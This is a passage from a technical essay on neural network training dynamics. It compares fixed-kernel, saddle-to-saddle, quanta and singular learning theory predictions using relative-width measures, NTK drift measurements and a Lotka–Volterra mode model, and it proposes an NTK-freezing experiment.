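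A fit made of sudden drops is even less informative because, as *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out, such drops can add up to any decreasing curve. Under a fixed kernel, the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so its curve can only keep flattening. A plateau followed by a fall in the average training loss would therefore count against a fixed kernel, but a smooth decline is compatible with both theories.

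### Comparing width with waiting time

Researchers can learn more by following one component. Let t₁₀, t₅₀ and t₉₀ be the times at which it has completed 10, 50 and 90 per cent of its total change. Its relative width is

(t₉₀ − t₁₀) / t₅₀

Under a fixed kernel, the remaining error is proportional to exp(−rt), where r is the decay rate. The width is then (ln 9)/r and the half-way time is (ln 2)/r, so the relative width is (ln 9)/(ln 2), or about 3.2. Neither the decay rate nor the size of the starting error affects this ratio.

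In the two-layer linear network, the ratio s/(σ − s) grows as exp(2σt), where s is the mode's current strength and σ its final strength. It has to grow from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln 81/(2σ). Dividing by the half-way time gives

relative width = ln 81 / ln(σ/s₀ − 1)

where s₀ is the starting strength. If the final strength is a million times the starting strength, the result is 0.32. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait but not the rise, so they reduce the relative width.

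The table also includes full-batch Muon, using the exact solution that Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) give in *From Parallel to Sequential*.

| Learning process | Relative width | t₉₀/t₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, any starting error | 3.17 | 21.9 |
| Two-layer linear network, thousandfold growth | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Two-layer linear network, millionfold growth | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Two-layer linear network, billionfold growth | 0.21 | 1.2 |
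| The same network under full-batch Muon, tiny starting weights | 0.89 | 3.0 |

Measuring the mode's squared error instead of its strength makes little difference. The fixed-kernel value stays the same, and 0.32 becomes 0.29.

Averaging over components with different learning times widens the drop, so a large relative width for a group of tokens doesn't prove that each token improved slowly. Changes in the learning rate also distort the curve by stretching or compressing parts of it. Zhang shows in *Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) that for small steps a learning-rate schedule only rescales time, so the accumulated learning rate is a better measure of training time than the number of steps.

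A component might also be delayed by another and then decay exponentially. If it starts at t = 10 and decays at a rate of 1, its relative width is only 0.21. The shape of the curve would reveal this, because an exponential reaches its half-way point 27 per cent of the way from t₁₀ to t₉₀, whereas the linear network's S-shaped curve reaches it midway.

Wang and colleagues' fits to language-model tokens match neither theory neatly. Early and late drops had nearly the same width in steps, so width relative to learning time fell as learning time rose. A fixed kernel would keep this relative width at 3.2, and the linear network would keep it nearly constant.

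### When an exponential looks like a step

Plots of training often use a logarithmic time axis, which makes even exponential decay look like a sudden drop between two plateaus. The first plateau is long because steps 1 to 10 take up as much space as steps 10,000 to 100,000. On an axis from 1 to a million steps, the middle 80 per cent of the drop takes up less than a quarter of the length.

On a logarithmic time axis, a mode that decays ten times as slowly as another has the same curve, shifted right by a factor of ten. Several modes of a fixed kernel can therefore look like a series of separate transitions, even though each mode improves fastest at the start of training.

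The logarithmic axis is still usable if researchers measure t₉₀/t₁₀, which is far larger for an exponential than for the two-layer network.

### What each theory predicts

In the next table, "derived" means the entry follows from a theory's equations, "observed" means it was found in at least one experiment, and "untested" means it has neither kind of support.

| Test | Fixed kernel | Saddle-to-saddle | Quanta | Singular learning theory |
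|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning order | Largest NTK eigenvalue first (derived, observed) | Strongest input–output correlation first (derived, observed) | Highest demand relative to complexity first (derived, observed) | Simple solutions first as data grow (derived for Bayesian learning) |
| Relative width | 3.2 (derived) | About 0.3 for millionfold growth (derived, observed in toy models) | Near 0, by assumption (untested) | No prediction (untested) |
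| Smaller starting weights | No change if the kernel stays fixed (derived) | Longer plateaus and smaller relative width (derived, observed) | No prediction (untested) | No change in the posterior (derived) |
| Muon | No general prediction (untested) | Weak modes catch up in full batches, but strong ones lead in small batches (derived, observed) | Rare skills catch up (untested) | No change in the posterior (derived) |
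| Higher skill frequency | Earlier in proportion (derived) | Earlier in proportion (derived) | Earlier in proportion (derived; order observed) | Fewer examples needed (derived for Bayesian learning) |
| Frozen representation | Exponential decay continues (derived) | Steps disappear (derived) | Skills that need new features never appear (untested) | One quadratic minimum under squared error, so no jumps (derived) |

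Changing how often a skill appears is the least useful test because the theories predict the same result. If each skill has its own examples, doubling a skill's frequency doubles its eigenvalue under a fixed kernel and its growth rate in a two-layer linear network. Both changes halve the learning time, which the quantization model also predicts. Using smaller starting weights separates the theories better, because only saddle-to-saddle learning predicts that this lengthens the plateau but not the rise.

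The effect of Muon depends on the batch size. Without noise, Muon's idealised update is the same size for a gradient of 0.1 as for one of 0.2. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the average update is about 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the size of the gradient matters again. Jacobs and Burkholz use this to explain why training with small batches learns the strongest modes first. Their simulations of matrix reconstruction showed the change from parallel to sequential learning, and smaller batches also gave representations with lower effective rank in vision and language models. But their two-layer formula does not reproduce the long delays in the simulations, possibly because it treats the noise as equally strong in every direction.

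The layer-freezing experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't test the last row of the table, because they measured spectral position rather than the learning curves of single components.

The entries for singular learning theory mostly concern the Bayesian posterior, which does not depend on the starting weights or the optimizer. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports one relevant measurement, in a toy network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units. At a transition around step 250, the loss fell from 0.0013 to 0.0008, and the estimated LLC fell from 0.243 to 0.075. If these estimates are accurate, the later solution has a lower free energy for any number of examples, so the trade-off between loss and degeneracy cannot explain why the transition came only around step 250.

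### How far the NTK moves

Whether a fixed kernel can describe a real network is a question that researchers can answer by measuring the NTK. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, did so for several image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared NTK matrices K and K′ from different times using

distance = 1 − Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (|K| |K′|)

where |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distance is 0.11. Doubling every entry gives a distance of zero, so this measure detects changes in the pattern of similarities but not in the overall speed of learning.

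The NTK changed rapidly for the first two or three passes through the data, then slowly and at a roughly constant speed. The slowdown also appeared in a run with a constant learning rate, so it doesn't require lowering the learning rate late in training.

Fort and colleagues tested when the NTK becomes useful by training a network normally, then replacing it with a linear approximation at different points, which kept the NTK fixed for the rest of training. Using the NTK from three or four passes through the data led to at most a third as many errors as using the starting NTK. Using the NTK from 30 to 90 passes essentially matched the network trained normally for all 200. Normal training during the first few passes still helped when the learning rate was very low, so large steps were not the only reason the starting NTK performed poorly.

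*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports an even clearer slowdown in a vision transformer. The NTK's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 of 800 passes and then stayed near zero. Heat maps of the matrix looked the same from pass 219 on. These measurements covered only ten training examples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the empirical NTK depends on which examples a researcher uses. The measurements are better evidence that the kernel changes quickly early in training than that it later stops changing completely.

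Similar measurements should be possible in language models of moderate size. *The Global Empirical NTK* describes calculations with the NTK of the hidden states in Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights. Two ways of doing the calculation agreed to within one part in 10,000. Repeating the calculation on successive checkpoints would show how much the kernel changes during training.

### A model with both steps and power laws

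Ziyin and colleagues derived a model that covers many kinds of layer near the start of training. The hidden units in a layer are interchangeable, as are attention heads and the experts in a mixture of experts, so swapping two of them leaves the output unchanged. If the starting weights are small and the layer is smooth, its output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀ + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ

where f₀ is the output when all the weights are zero, wᵢ lists the weights of unit i, and the matrix A(x) depends on the architecture and the input. The formula contains only products of two weights. In a two-layer network, these are products of an input weight and an output weight, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. In an attention layer, only the weights that carry and read out information appear at this level. Those that decide where to attend have a weaker effect at first, so the layer starts out by averaging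 over its inputs.

If the matrices A(x) have the same eigenvectors for all the training data, the strength zₖ of each mode follows

dzₖ/dt = zₖ (rₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼ zⱼ)

This is the Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use for competing species. Here rₖ is the mode's growth rate, and Cₖⱼ measures how much mode j holds back mode k. If different modes don't interact, each follows an S-shaped curve and reaches half its final strength at time (1/rₖ) ln(rₖ/(Cₖₖε)), where ε is its starting strength. As in the linear network, a smaller ε moves the transitions further apart.

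If the growth rate of mode k falls as k⁻ᵇ and its contribution to the loss falls as k⁻ᵃ, the combined loss falls with time t as t^(−(a − 1)/b). A fixed kernel gives the same exponent, although here every mode rises in a step.

Ziyin and colleagues tested the approximation on a two-layer network, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer. They used Adam and gradient descent with and without momentum. The approximation closely followed the original networks on artificial targets when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, but it visibly failed when the standard deviation was 0.2. In a separate test, a network given sine waves as inputs showed the predicted power law, but a standard tanh network given the raw input did not.

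The power law in this model thus depends on an assumption about the data and the representation, which is that the growth rates themselves follow a power law. Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether real data produces such growth rates. Their derivation also excludes ReLU units and normalization layers, and they saw other plateaus that they attribute to products of three or more weights. Their exponent describes how loss changes over training time, not how it changes with model size or the amount of data.

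### Rivals or different regimes?

Fixed-kernel and saddle-to-saddle learning are special cases of one equation. Zhang starts from the fact that, with squared error and very small steps, the residual always satisfies

dr/dt = −Θ(t)r

where Θ(t) is the NTK at time t. A constant Θ gives exponential decay, and eigenvalues that grow as the network learns give the steps of the linear network. When the eigenvectors rotate, error moves from one mode to another without changing the total. To obtain a power law from this general equation, Zhang has to assume a particular form for the transfer of error between groups of modes.

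The theory of discrete skills is compatible with either case, because a quantum could be a mode that grows in a step. Its distinctive claim is that each skill is either present or absent and that the network reuses the same skill across many examples. Singular learning theory is also compatible with any of these dynamics until someone uses it to predict which solution a network will move to next, or when.

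*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), proposes that a mature theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it fails. Fixed-kernel theory does well on the last criterion because researchers can measure whether the kernel has changed. The quadratic model also has an explicit condition, which is that the starting weights must be small. The quantization model is harder to refute because its skills have no agreed definition outside artificial tasks.

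### A decisive experiment

The most informative experiment would freeze the NTK just before a network learns something. Researchers could plant about 30 simple rules in artificial text at known frequencies and train a small transformer to follow them. The transformer should have no normalization layers, because these could undo changes in the size of the weights. It should train on squared error with plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate, since the predicted widths assume these conditions.

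The researchers would train the network from three sizes of starting weights, with several random seeds for each. Whenever its strength on a rule reached 1 per cent of the final value, they would make a linear approximation of the network at that point and continue training both. If the kernel is effectively fixed, the two should learn the rule at the same rate, with a relative width near 3.2 for every starting size. If the rule's own growth speeds up its learning, the approximation should fall behind, and the relative width in normal training should be smaller for smaller starting weights. In the two-layer linear network, the approximation would take about 15 times as long as the original to reach half strength.

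An experiment could test for reusable skills by placing each rule in one common context and in another that is ten times rarer. If the network learns the rule as a single quantum, its errors should drop in both contexts at the same time. A fixed kernel could produce the same result if it already treats the contexts as similar, so the experiment would also need to measure, before training, the NTK entries that link the two contexts.

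Singular learning theory needs a different comparison because its free-energy formula depends on the number of examples, not the number of steps. The researchers would first measure the loss and LLC of reference networks with and without each rule. They would use these measurements to calculate how many distinct examples should make the solution with the rule preferable. They would then train new networks for equally long on different amounts of data and check whether the rule appears near that number.

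Freezing the NTK at several later points in the same runs would show when each description stops being accurate. Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that a network could learn its first rules in steps and its last ones with a nearly fixed kernel.
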